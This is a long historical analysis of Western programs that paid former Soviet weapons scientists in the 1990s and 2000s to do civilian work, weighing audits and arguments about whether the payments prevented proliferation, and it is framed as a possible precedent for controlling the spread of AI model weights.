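# The containment of Soviet weapons scientists' expertise as a precedent for controlling AI models

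## Soviet weapons experts after 1991 and the programs created for them

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of weapons experts, people with the knowledge and practiced skill to design, make or test nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them. The successor states could barely pay them, and Western governments feared that some would go to work for Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. Officials called this risk "brain drain", meaning that weapons experts would move to states seeking such weapons or sell their services to them. For roughly two decades, Western governments paid for "redirection", which moved the experts into civilian research and other civilian work through grants, contracts or new jobs. These programs are now a possible precedent for controlling advanced AI models, which contain skill drawn from expert labor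 in a form that anyone with the file can copy.

### The workforce and the collapse

No government had a reliable count of Soviet weapons experts. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told a Senate committee in January 1992 that nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked in nuclear weapons production and that one or two thousand of them had the skills to design a weapon, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*. That November, a British minister told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production and that only 2,000 to 3,000 had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard, 1992). The totals differ widely, presumably because Gates counted everyone in the industry, but both estimates put the number of people a foreign bomb program would most want to hire in the low thousands.

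The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), the largest of the redirection programs, produced a working estimate that Russia had a core research staff of 10,000 to 20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians across nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It estimated that another 40,000 to 50,000 people there had knowledge that could interest a hostile state. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), a review that the Pentagon requested, repeats these figures.

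The Soviet Union ran its biological program in secret and in breach of a 1972 treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* puts the program's peak staff at 60,000, and Tucker and Vogel's *Preventing the Proliferation of Chemical and Biological Weapon Materials and Know-How* (2000) puts it at roughly 65,000. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, gives a figure of about 70,000 from Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a deputy director of Biopreparat, the program's ostensibly civilian arm. These figures are hard to reconcile with the ISTC's total for three kinds of weapon unless most of the biological staff were support staff. Biopreparat's make-up suggests that many were, since only about 9,000 of its some 40,000 employees were scientists and engineers. But Tucker also pointed out that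 technicians had picked up sensitive knowledge, so a count of people with doctorates would have been too low. Missile skills were even more widespread. The Heritage Foundation cited an estimate that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people had skills that would help a country build ballistic missiles.

Many of the nuclear experts lived in ten closed cities, which the Soviet state had built far from other towns from the 1940s on. The cities were left off maps, and each was known by the name of a distant administrative center plus a postal code, such as Chelyabinsk-70. Residents needed permission to leave. According to Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001), they received higher pay, better food and generally free housing in return, which drew top graduates from the best universities. The International Reporting Project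 puts the cities' combined population at 760,000. The missile cities were less isolated but had much the same status.

The weapons institutes depended on the central budget, which collapsed. Arzamas-16, one of the two main nuclear design laboratories, told the National Research Council that its state funding had fallen to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. The Council repeatedly heard that a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month and that salaries often went unpaid for months. When an institute won a contract, the money usually went to back pay. Tucker and Vogel found that the average wage at the chemical and biological institutes was also $100 a month, which many institutes could not pay. The main chemical weapons institute in Moscow had laid off about half of its scientific staff by the fall of 1995.

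Hardship at Chelyabinsk-70, the other main design laboratory, lasted for years. When US Secretary of State James Baker visited in February 1992, its deputy director told reporters that the best-paid scientists earned about 1,500 rubles a month, or less than $15 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*. In October 1996 the laboratory's director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself, leaving a note that gave shame as part of the reason. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) reports that his staff had gone five months without pay and that their wages, when they came, averaged about $30 a month.

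Conditions had not recovered by the end of the decade. The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. He found that more than 62% of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month and that 58% of the experts there had taken second jobs. At the missile enterprises, 28% had second jobs, and 21% said they would work in another country's military complex. Dollar salaries from different years are hard to compare because the ruble's value fluctuated sharply and institutes differed in the housing and services they still provided, so the months without pay are firmer evidence of distress than the converted salaries.

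### What governments feared

Baker told the scientists at Chelyabinsk-70 that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation". A weapons program spends most of its time trying designs and processes that fail and finding out why. Soviet institutes had done this for decades, and the specific worry was that a state that hired their staff might acquire the results in months.

Gates (1992) gave an intelligence estimate in *1992 Congressional Hearings* that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2000, "barring significant technical input from abroad". Press reports later described such input in the biological field. The *Times* of London reported that Iran had hired leading Russian biological weapons experts, who had "saved years of experiments", and the *New York Times* reported in 1998 that at least five had gone there, for $5,000 a month instead of their usual $100.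 Tucker and Vogel cite both stories but concede that the scale of the problem was hard to know. These newspaper accounts establish that Iran was recruiting, but they are much weaker evidence that the recruits sped up its weapons development.

Governments worried about people as well as documents because part of weapons expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working beside others, and which written instructions do not fully convey. Pikayev and Wolfsthal, in the introduction to Tikhonov, knew of only one attempt by a large group to emigrate, in 1992, when Russian authorities took missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. They added that experts could share their knowledge without emigrating, by computer, fax and telephone, and that such transfers would be hard to detect. Tucker called this "moonlighting by modem" in Issues in Science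 and Technology.

Some of the Russians involved thought the alarm was exaggerated. Chelyabinsk-70's deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had left the laboratory and that, as far as he knew, nobody there had received a foreign offer. He thought Western talk of brain drain was giving people the idea of leaving. The laboratory's scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, wanted Western money, but not as pay for doing nothing. He said specialists needed interesting work as well as something to live on.

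### The programs

The legal basis for the American part of the effort was the Nunn-Lugar amendment, which Congress passed in late 1991 and which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Programs for the people who had made the weapons followed. The four main ones were:

| Program | Dates | Main funders | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), Moscow | Agreement November 1992; operating from March 1994 | United States, European Union, Japan | Civilian research by weapons experts in Russia and other former Soviet states |
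| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) | Agreement 1993; in force May 1994; operating from 1995 | United States, Canada, Sweden; later the European Union and Japan | The same, for experts in Ukraine and later several neighboring states |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) | From 1994, under several later names | US Department of Energy | Joint projects between weapons institutes, US laboratories and US companies, with a commercial product in view |
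| Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) | September 1998 to September 2006 | US Department of Energy | Civilian jobs in the closed nuclear cities, and a smaller Russian weapons complex |

The ISTC began as a German proposal in 1991. Baker described the plan to the Chelyabinsk-70 scientists as a clearinghouse for peaceful projects, and the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed the founding agreement on November 27, 1992. The agreement then stalled in the Russian parliament. According to the National Research Council, deputies objected that diplomatic immunity would give the center's foreign staff a license to spy and that its auditors would gain entry to secret sites. President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament before it ratified the agreement, and the four parties went ahead under a provisional protocol. The center opened on March 2, 1994, more than two years after Baker's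 visit.

Some help arrived sooner. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, gave emergency grants of $500 to more than 25,000 scientists, though it served basic researchers in general rather than weapons experts specifically. Scientists from the US nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos also began joint work with Arzamas-16 almost as soon as the Soviet Union fell.

The ISTC grew quickly after it opened. By March 1996 it had funded 236 projects involving more than 12,000 scientists, and it paid the grants directly to the researchers. Of the specialists in its projects in 1995, 63% had a background in nuclear weapons, 16% in missiles, 4% in biological weapons and 3% in chemical weapons. The biological share was very small for a program with a staff of 60,000 or more, and in 1999 Tucker was still arguing that the funding was not in proportion to the danger.

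Planners expected the work to be temporary. According to Pikayev and Wolfsthal, people at the time described the science centers as technical "dating services" between Western grants and ex-Soviet experts, which would support the experts until the Russian economy could employ them. That took far longer than expected, and the two Department of Energy programs tried to create lasting jobs in the meantime. IPP, originally called the Industrial Partnering Program, started with $35 million from Congress and looked for technologies that a company might eventually sell. The NCI concentrated on the closed cities. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit for Congress, lists the NCI's two aims as creating sustainable jobs for the scientists and shrinking the weapons complex faster.

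Sources disagree about when the Nuclear Cities Initiative ended. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and Russia's atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, signed the agreement on September 22, 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign 'Nuclear Cities' Agreement* (1998). Its five-year term lapsed in September 2003, and the Congressional Research Service dates the program's cancellation to late 2003. But the National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006) shows that approved projects continued in three of the ten cities under an interim arrangement. The Arms Control Association dates the program's expiry to September 22, 2006, after last-minute talks failed to save it.

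The other programs declined at different rates. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, which moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan and continued working with other states. The Congressional Research Service reports that the center had by then supported more than 70,000 people. Congress gave IPP's successor no money for fiscal year 2014. President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the STCU in a memorandum of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum does not list the ISTC.

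The United States spent more than $1.2 billion from 1991 through 2008, or about $70 million a year, to keep weapons expertise from spreading out of the former Soviet states, according to Weiner, who studied four of the American programs. If the government had divided the money evenly among the roughly 60,000 people in the ISTC's estimate for Russia, each would have received a little under $100 a month, close to a mid-level researcher's salary. It didn't divide the money that way, and part of it went to things other than pay, but at Russian wages in the 1990s, a sum that was small in an American defense budget could have matched the pay of the whole group.

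### The comparison with AI models

The Soviet case can be compared with AI because both involve expertise that can leave the place where it was developed. Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine what the model can do. Developers train their models on text, computer code and worked solutions from many skilled people, some hired for the purpose, so the file holds skill drawn from all that work. A Soviet laboratory lost expertise one person at a time, as staff left or talked, whereas someone who copies a weights file gets everything in it at once, at almost no cost, and the owner still has the original.

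How much control a developer keeps over a model depends first on how it releases the model. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's own computers, where the developer can monitor, limit or cut off people's use of it. Even without the weights, a customer can collect a strong model's answers and train another model on them, which can pass on some of the strong model's abilities. Developers call this distillation.

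## The case that paying experts kept their skills at home

Whether the Soviet programs are worth copying depends first on whether they worked, and the fullest arguments that they did came mostly from people who had helped run them. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, called the ISTC a "safety valve" that had helped prevent a large outflow of weapons scientists. Victor Alessi had been the first American member of the center's governing board, and Ronald Lehman chaired it. Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, also defended the payments in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), but had more doubts about how long their effect would last. The National Research Council's 1996 committee was more independent, though it still had ties to the center. The Council is the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, where Schweitzer had worked before he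 went to Moscow, and the center's staff helped arrange the committee's visits.

Supporters of the grants argued that most weapons experts wanted to stay in their own countries and work as scientists, and that a modest income would let them do so. None of these supporters thought a grant would stop someone determined to sell. Alessi and Lehman conceded that "some people have their price", and the National Research Council wrote that the center could not by itself prevent "determined espionage".

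### How a grant worked

Every grant began with a written proposal. According to Alessi and Lehman, a lead institute such as Arzamas-16 worked with several others in a typical Russian project, and the proposal listed the names, specialties and experience of the participating scientists. The center's statute, which the National Research Council reprinted, also called for a budget that separated salaries from equipment, materials, travel and overhead, and for assurances that auditors could inspect the work.

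The host government screened the proposal next, and no project could proceed without its written consent. Russian officials also certified that the scientists on the list had weapons expertise. The State Department could not independently check this, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of the ISTC and its Ukrainian counterpart. Russia could therefore keep an institute out of the program by not putting it forward. By 2001, four biological institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the funders had no access to some of the people who worried them most.

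Proposals that passed went to the center's Scientific Advisory Committee, whose members could each consult up to three outside experts and had 30 days to reply. The National Research Council reported that the ISTC, in its own two-year review, found this timetable "difficult or impossible" to keep. Each funding government also reviewed the proposals itself. In the United States, scientists judged the technical merit, while officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for work that conflicted with American policy or could help a weapons program. They rejected one design for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

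In 1996 the United States required that 60% of the people on projects it funded have weapons experience, although the ISTC itself set no quota. By 2001 American reviewers required senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of the team unless another funder shared the cost. The remaining places could go to civilians. Alessi and Lehman welcomed this because weapons scientists moving into an unfamiliar field needed colleagues who already knew it.

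The governing board, which usually met three times a year, gave the final approval. Each funder chose which projects to pay for, alone or with others, instead of paying into a common pool, but all the funders had to agree to every project. Good proposals always outnumbered the grants. Before the board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow center, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. Once a project was funded, the center signed an agreement with the institute that set a work plan, a schedule and the conditions for payment. In 1998 the average project received about $320,000 and ran for 30 months.

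The center paid scientists directly. They recorded their time on timesheets, their institute sent in a financial report every quarter, and once the center had checked the report, it deposited each person's pay in that person's bank account. The founding agreement, reprinted by the National Research Council, exempted this income from Russian tax. The institute could charge up to 10% for overhead such as heat and electricity. GAO reported that by 2001 a senior weapons scientist earned $20 to $22 a day from a grant, for at most 220 days a year, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

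Paying scientists directly kept a director from spending the grant on back pay for the whole staff. The National Research Council noted that directors could still shift a grant holder's ordinary salary to colleagues to even out their pay, so a scientist's income might not rise by the full amount of the grant.

At least once during each project, technical specialists and accountants from the center spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared the timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at experiments or prototypes. The institute had at least 20 days' notice and could keep the visitors out of areas unconnected with the project. If the institute broke the terms, the center could end the project and demand its money and equipment back. The visitors saw only the work the center paid for, and GAO pointed out that the funders knew little about how scientists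 spent the rest of their time.

Alessi and Lehman thought this arrangement explained much of the center's success. Russia had a vote, supplied the building and some of the staff, and could tell its own public that it was a partner in an international body rather than a recipient of American charity. They wrote that other American programs stalled whenever the Russian government slowed down, while the ISTC kept approving projects. Schweitzer was later more critical, and according to the summary of his book *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, the Western and Asian funders went on treating Russia as a recipient of aid for too long.

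### What the 1996 committee found

The committee relied mostly on conversations. Its members, largely from industry, the military and universities, went to Russia in November 1995, and smaller groups returned in May 1996. The National Research Council reported that they visited or met people from 13 institutes and spoke with about 100 scientists. All 13 institutes had ISTC grants, so their staff had good reason to praise the center to visitors who might influence its funding, and the committee had no comparable set of unfunded institutes. Its accounts also came from people who had stayed. At the microbiology center in Obolensk, a former biological weapons institute south of Moscow, half of the staff had left since 1990, including many of the best scientists, and those who remained did not know, or would not say, where their former colleagues were.

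By March 1996, ISTC grants had supported about 12,500 scientists and engineers, most of whom had weapons skills. On average, a grant covered half of a researcher's time. At Arzamas-16, some 50 projects paid about 1,200 people for roughly half their hours. Several of the institutes the committee visited got between 10% and 50% of their budgets from the ISTC, but the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research institute in Moscow, got less than 2%. The 12,500 grant recipients equal about a fifth of the roughly 60,000 people in the ISTC's estimate for Russia, and at half time the grants paid for about a tenth of that group's working hours. Both fractions are on the high side, because the 12,500 included people without weapons skills and people in other former Soviet states.

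The committee concluded that the ISTC had met its primary objective of giving weapons scientists other work. Visits and project records could confirm this, but it was harder to show that the work had kept anyone from selling weapons expertise. The National Research Council knew of no data showing that people with crucial expertise had gone to hostile states, and credited the ISTC with part of this result. It attributed the rest to Russian controls on people with security clearances and to the scientists' wish to work in their own country, but admitted that both were very hard to measure.

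The pattern of grants makes it even harder to judge how much the center contributed. The two nuclear design laboratories received more grants than any other institutes because the center wanted to reach the core of the weapons complex, where losing scientists would have done the most damage. But the committee thought that scientists at one of them, Arzamas-16, were less likely than others to take a foreign offer, since the city was remote and the government controlled their movements.

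Some critics in Washington had complained that a scientist on a half-time grant could spend the other half on Russian weapons. The center's officials replied that their aim was to give scientists fewer reasons to sell their knowledge to others, not to end weapons research in Russia. They therefore counted scientists who split their time between a warhead and an ISTC project as a success. The committee accepted this reasoning and found no sign that the center's money was paying for military work.

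The committee was less satisfied with the effort to move the institutes into a market economy, where it saw "only limited success". The typical weapons scientist had never had to choose a problem that a customer would pay to solve. The committee met one researcher, at the Institute of Radioengineering and Electronics, who had started a company to make laser measuring instruments. He had more orders than he could fill and was setting up a German subsidiary, but the committee thought he was probably an exception. Russian industry had little money for research. One scientist told the committee to forget about markets for now and concentrate on keeping the scientific workforce alive.

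An expert who finishes a 30-month project and finds no civilian employer goes back to earning $100 a month and still has the same skills to sell. The committee's recommendations in *Future ISTC Objectives and Goals* (National Academies Press) reflect that problem. The State Department planned to cut its contribution almost to zero by 2003, but the committee wanted core funding to continue until then and probably longer. It warned that a sudden withdrawal could increase the danger significantly.

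### The choice an expert faced

None of the defenders wrote their reasoning as a formula, but it amounts to a simple rule. An expert stays when

*home pay + grant + status + attachment > foreign offer − risks*

with every term in dollars a month. Status is the value to the expert of being a respected working scientist at home, and attachment is the value of family, colleagues and country. The risks are those of accepting the offer, such as arrest, an employer who does not pay, or a bad conscience.

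The usual figure for home pay is $100 a month. In the *New York Times* report on Iran's recruiting, the offer was $5,000 a month. Schweitzer, who was visiting the same institutes at the same time to look for public health projects that Americans could join, repeated that figure and thought the salary was the one clear detail in a vague story. The grant paid $21 a day for a maximum of 220 days, which comes to $4,620 a year, or $385 a month. A half-time grant comes to about $190 a month. Schweitzer similarly estimated that a year of a talented Russian's work would cost about $5,000.

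| Situation | Monthly income at home | What status, attachment and risks must be worth together |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | $100 | $4,900 |
| Half-time grant | about $290 | about $4,710 |
| Full-time grant | about $485 | about $4,515 |

A half-time grant closed about 4% of the gap between the salary and the offer, and a full-time grant about 8%. These figures come from different years and assume that the institute kept paying the salary, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the salary plus the grant close to the offer. The funders could not have matched the offer either. Paying $5,000 a month to 12,500 people would have cost $750 million a year, whereas the ISTC committed about $175 million to projects in roughly its first four years. If the grants kept people at home, it must have been for some reason other than paying more than Iran.

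Perhaps a dollar was worth far more to a scientist on $100 a month than to one on $5,000. A common rule of thumb in economics is that every doubling of income is worth the same to a person. Going from $100 to $5,000 takes between five and six doublings, and going from $290 to $5,000 takes about four, so a half-time grant that raised a scientist's income from $100 to $290 would close more than a quarter of the gap. It would have done more for someone whose salary had not arrived for months, since it might have been the family's only regular income. Alessi and Lehman had this in mind when they wrote that the ISTC let people stay "with dignity and with a living wage". They thought desperation was the main danger, and relieving it cost much less than matching a foreign salary.

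Grants could also raise a scientist's standing. Soviet weapons experts had belonged to an elite, but by the late 1990s, Schweitzer reported, Russians ranked scientists and engineers with soldiers at the bottom of the list of respected professions. An ISTC grant had passed review in several countries, and the National Research Council described it as a "seal of quality" that helped its holder win other funding. The council's committee thought that demoralized scientists were easier to recruit and that foreign recognition countered the demoralization. That is plausible, and it would add to the status term without adding to the cost, but the committee's only evidence was testimony from grateful grant holders.

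The committee put most weight on contact with foreign colleagues. It wrote that it "strongly believes" scientists with more Western contacts would be less likely to accept offers from hostile governments. Friends at an American laboratory improve the prospects of a scientist who stays, and taking a job in Tehran would ruin those prospects. But fostering this contact was one of the things the center did least well. Many of the foreign collaborators named in proposals did little more than make one short visit a year, and grants could not pay for their travel. Researchers at Arzamas-16 and elsewhere complained to the committee that Americans who had warmly supported their proposals then took little part.

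Contact may also have encouraged emigration to the West. The committee said that grant holders were less likely to emigrate "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States". Such moves were acceptable to the funders but a loss to Russia. Schweitzer worried about them more than the committee did. For university faculty and students, he recommended longer grants, of about five years, with less foreign travel.

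Schweitzer thought that attachment and risk, neither of which depended on the grants, were both strong reasons for scientists to keep their skills at home. He expected few people in sensitive laboratories to respond to an unknown foreigner without official permission, partly because they were loyal to Russia and their institutes and partly because they understood what their knowledge could do. He also thought that Russians were wary of Muslim countries, and that the state of biology in most of the Middle East would put off a serious biologist. He cited press reports of Moscow physicists who were ready to repair video recorders for a living but said they had turned down approaches from Middle Eastern countries. At one institute, even the managers had gone three years without pay.

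The payments changed the outcome only for people who would otherwise have narrowly decided to leave, and the defenders' case is difficult to establish because nobody knows how many there were. If status, attachment and risk were together worth more than $4,900 a month to almost everyone, almost everyone would have stayed without a grant. If they were worth only a few hundred dollars, a grant of $190 could not have held anyone with a firm offer. Schweitzer himself doubted that grants were "a pivotal factor" for most researchers deciding whether to stay in Russian science, though that is a different decision from whether to help a foreign weapons program.

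The best reply is that the funders could not tell in advance who was close to selling their skills or who would get an offer. The committee feared that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. In the early 1990s, some officials in Washington had hoped to narrow the problem to about 500 people: 200 nuclear specialists, 200 rocket specialists and 100 specialists in chemical and biological weapons. Schweitzer called these estimates "grossly off the mark". He argued that they counted people who could lead a weapons program, but most countries of concern already had leaders. Those countries needed specialists to fill in technical details, and engineers and technicians who knew how to turn a design into a working weapon. He put the number of people with such experience at 60,000, half of them from the aerospace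 industry. If he was right, small payments to many people made more sense than large payments to a few, even if most of the recipients would never have sold their skills.

The rule also assumes that an expert has to leave to sell. Someone who stayed in Russia and gave advice by fax, or on a short trip abroad, kept the salary, the grant and everything else on the left-hand side of the rule unless somebody found out. Schweitzer wrote that in the early 1990s short, officially approved trips had seemed a more likely route than emigration. A grant can help prevent this kind of sale by making the expert less needy or by giving the expert something to lose. The American reviewers tried to use the threat of losing funding. They turned down institutes that worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields, and in early 1999 the US government made two Moscow institutes ineligible for its money because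 of their dealings with Iran. Schweitzer saw little sign that such threats worked. He wrote that Russian institutes chose between foreign partners by comparing how much cash each would bring.

Officials had counted on a quick economic recovery, so the programs paid for projects of one or two years, and many grants ran out while the crisis continued. Schweitzer summed up the doctrine as keeping people too busy to look to rogue states. Cynics called it bribery that nobody could keep up, and he admitted they had been right about many projects, which ended with the first grant. He thought perhaps 15% of the projects under way among the best Russian researchers had a chance of interesting international business, and another 15% might find a market in Russia. Most had little commercial value. He concluded that people needed "work, not welfare".

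Even a few years' delay could have been worth paying for, though. Schweitzer expected former weapons experts to grow rusty and lose interest in weapons over time. A foreign program would then have less reason to pay $5,000 a month for them. A grant that only postponed the decision could therefore still have had some effect after the money stopped.

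## The case that the payments did little of the containing

Most critics of the programs accepted that the grants had relieved hardship in the early 1990s. But they doubted that the money explained why so few experts had sold their skills, and they thought much of it had gone to people with little expertise worth selling. GAO audited the programs for Congress, and Mark Kramer, a Harvard specialist on Russia, reviewed them in a chapter of Sokolski and Riisager's *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (2002). Weiner asked why programs backed by so many committed people had found new careers for so few experts.

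### The 2007 audit

The most detailed numbers are for IPP, the Department of Energy program that paired weapons institutes with American companies. By April 2007 the department reported that IPP had supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. GAO spent over a year checking both figures and published its results in December 2007.

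The auditors examined 207 of IPP's 929 projects, chosen to cover a range of places, costs and American laboratories. They could obtain or reconstruct payment records for 97 of the 207. They also interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes and 14 American companies.

The 97 projects had paid 6,453 people. GAO found that 3,472 of them, or 54%, had claimed no weapons experience on the forms they filled in to collect their pay. The department's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have had such experience before 1991, and 58 projects fell short. According to the records, 972 people, or 15%, were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union broke up. After an earlier audit, in 1999, Congress had barred IPP from supplementing the income of scientists who had never worked on weapons. If the forms were accurate, a good deal of the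 money went to people Congress had apparently meant to exclude.

One problem was that the proposed team could differ from the team that did the work. The proposal for one project, a $1 million search for useful biological compounds, listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152. The auditors found no updated list of participants in the department's files.

The evidence for the job figures was even weaker. The department did not verify the numbers it received from the companies and institutes. GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects the department considered commercial successes and could not confirm that many of the jobs existed. At one Russian institute, where the department had reported 350 new jobs, officials said only 160 people had been employed, most of them part-time.

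The 54% may not hold for all 16,770 people, because the auditors did not choose their projects at random. It also depends on what participants were willing to declare. Three officials at American laboratories told GAO that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds, and some people with secret careers may have left the question blank. But this difficulty undermines the department's figures just as much, because its laboratories judged people's backgrounds from personal acquaintance and anecdote.

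The department answered at a hearing in January 2008, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Combating Nuclear Proliferation* (2008). Adam Scheinman, the official responsible for the program, rejected the auditors' number and said the department had checked and found that more than half of the participants had weapons expertise. He counted experience with the underlying technologies as well as with the weapons themselves. Even so, he could not say that the program had reached its 60% minimum. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, had already read out an internal note on the guidance. The note proposed lowering the minimum to 50% "once the current GAO business is over". Scheinman denied that this was the department's attitude.

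Republican staff on the committee found that IPP was funding three of the 18 Russian institutes where, according to a State Department list, brain drain was the greatest threat. John Dingell, who chaired the full committee, added that senior Energy officials had told his staff that the Russians would never let them near anyone they really cared about. Such a restriction would seriously limit any program of this kind, but the count describes 2008, not the years when institutes could not pay their staff. The auditors' own witness, Robert Robinson, had "no doubt" that the program had been very useful in the period after the Soviet collapse.

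### Part-time grants

Most grant holders kept their old jobs. About half of the scientists in the two science centers' projects in 2000 put in no more than a few days that year, and about 3% worked on them nearly full-time. According to Kramer, 21,275 people received at least one day's pay from the ISTC in 2000, and they worked on its projects for an average of 59 days. That is equivalent to about 5,700 people working the ISTC's maximum of 220 paid days a year. Kramer estimated that 60,000 to 75,000 people had the skills that posed the greatest danger, so even if every participant belonged to that group, the ISTC paid for less than a tenth of the group's working time.

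The ISTC prohibited weapons work only under its own grants, so scientists could still do it during the part of the year when they weren't working on a grant. Kramer concluded that even perfectly designed programs would have contributed little, because there were too many experts to employ.

The center's officials had told the 1996 committee that they counted people who still did some weapons work as successes, because the aim was to prevent sales abroad. This is a fair description of the purpose. But if a weapons job at home kept experts from selling their knowledge, most of the credit belongs to the Russian state, which employed them for most of the year.

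The Russian government also approved sharp pay rises for nuclear weapons scientists in 1999 and again in 2000. Kramer reported that they earned two to three times the average wage after these rises.

The state could also stop scientists from leaving. Anyone who had handled state secrets could be refused permission to go abroad for five years after last seeing them, and the authorities could extend the ban. Anyone who broke it faced up to ten years in prison. Kramer thought these restrictions were perhaps the most important limit on departures from the weapons complex. But they were looser in the years when the grants mattered most. Between June 1994 and June 1995, an appeals commission heard 198 cases from people refused permission because of the secrets they knew, and it rejected only 16. The commission became stricter later in the decade, when fewer scientists wanted to leave. A travel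 ban also could not stop an expert from giving advice by fax or e-mail.

Kramer would have preferred to move the experts and their families to the West, which would have taken them out of Russian weapons work altogether, but the restrictions ruled this out. Congress had tried it on a small scale in 1992, with a law that offered permanent residence to up to 750 former Soviet weapons scientists. Russian politicians accused the United States of opening the way to a mass departure, and later American programs aimed mainly to employ the scientists in their own countries. Kramer thought Moscow would never let tens of thousands go. He recommended instead bringing 15,000 to 20,000 Russian high school students to the United States each year, in the hope that fewer of the next generation would choose weapons work.

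### Money for weapons institutes

The US grants were meant to occupy the people who had built the Soviet arsenal, but they also helped the institutes hire those people's successors. They paid for equipment and overhead and gave good people a reason to stay. At 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO contacted, officials said IPP helped them keep their facilities running and recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or other Western countries.

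The Russian nuclear weapons complex was in no danger of disappearing. By Kramer's figures, its institutes and plants still employed 125,000 to 130,000 people in early 2001, compared with 150,000 to 160,000 in Soviet times. He warned that Western grants might have become a subsidy that helped keep the complex going.

Scheinman defended hiring younger people. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the projects could not get a technology to market if they relied only on specialists born in the 1930s and 1940s. Richard Stratford, speaking for the State Department, argued that staff at a solvent institute would be less tempted to sell their expertise. He had a point, since an institute that closed would have put all of its experts out of work at once.

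By the time of the audit, the subsidy probably made little difference. The Russian government was raising salaries itself, and from November 2000 it exempted hundreds of young specialists at four nuclear weapons sites from military service, which many young Russians dreaded. The atomic energy ministry recruited more than 2,100 new employees in 2000 and again in 2001, and it would very likely have found recruits without IPP.

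The objection is stronger for the early and middle 1990s, when some institutes had little other income, but the grants also did the most good in those years. Weiner counts them as a success because American money then meant "the difference between life and death" for some institutes. These are largely the same payments that Kramer treats as a subsidy, and readers will judge them differently depending on whether they worry more about Russia's own arsenal or Iran's.

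Some of the institutes also had Iranian customers. After the hearing, the Department of Energy reviewed its projects and gave the House Committee on Energy and Commerce its interim findings in March 2008. It had found no evidence that American money or technology had supported Iranian nuclear projects, and no payments to people at institutes under American sanctions. But IPP had funded institutes that worked in Iran, and in some cases the department had learned of the Iranian work only after its own project had ended. It canceled two projects and put others on hold. Weiner wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* that the auditors had identified institutes involved with Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, and that opponents of the program used this, inaccurately, to argue that the United States was funding an Iranian weapons program.

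### Counting people instead of sales

At the hearing, Robinson read out a sentence from the Department of Energy's own 2006 review of IPP. The reviewers had found no hard evidence that the program had "prevented the migration of even a single scientist". Members of Congress returned to this finding several times, and one contrasted it with IPP's $300 million cost. Robinson called the review a loose collection of observations and did not treat the finding as final.

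He was right to be careful, because the sentence could be true of a program that worked very well. A sale that never takes place leaves no record. What the programs needed to know can be written as

*sales prevented = people paid × (chance of selling without a grant − chance of selling with one)*

and they knew only the number of people paid. Suppose that IPP's payments lowered the chance that a recipient would sell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. With 16,770 recipients, the program would have prevented about 17 sales, which could easily justify its cost. If the payments lowered the chance from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, the expected number is about 0.17, and the program probably prevented none. The department would have reported 16,770 people to Congress in both cases. The auditors' finding matters here too: if half of the recipients had no weapons skills, they had nothing to sell, and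 both results fall by half.

Scheinman more or less conceded the problem when he told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he did not think success could be measured "by absence of an activity". He proposed to measure it by the level of engagement with scientists. He also said that the department had information about institutes that had perhaps chosen to work with the United States instead of with suspect partners, but that he could discuss it only in another setting. That information would be the right kind of evidence, but without the details nobody outside the government can tell how many institutes it concerned.

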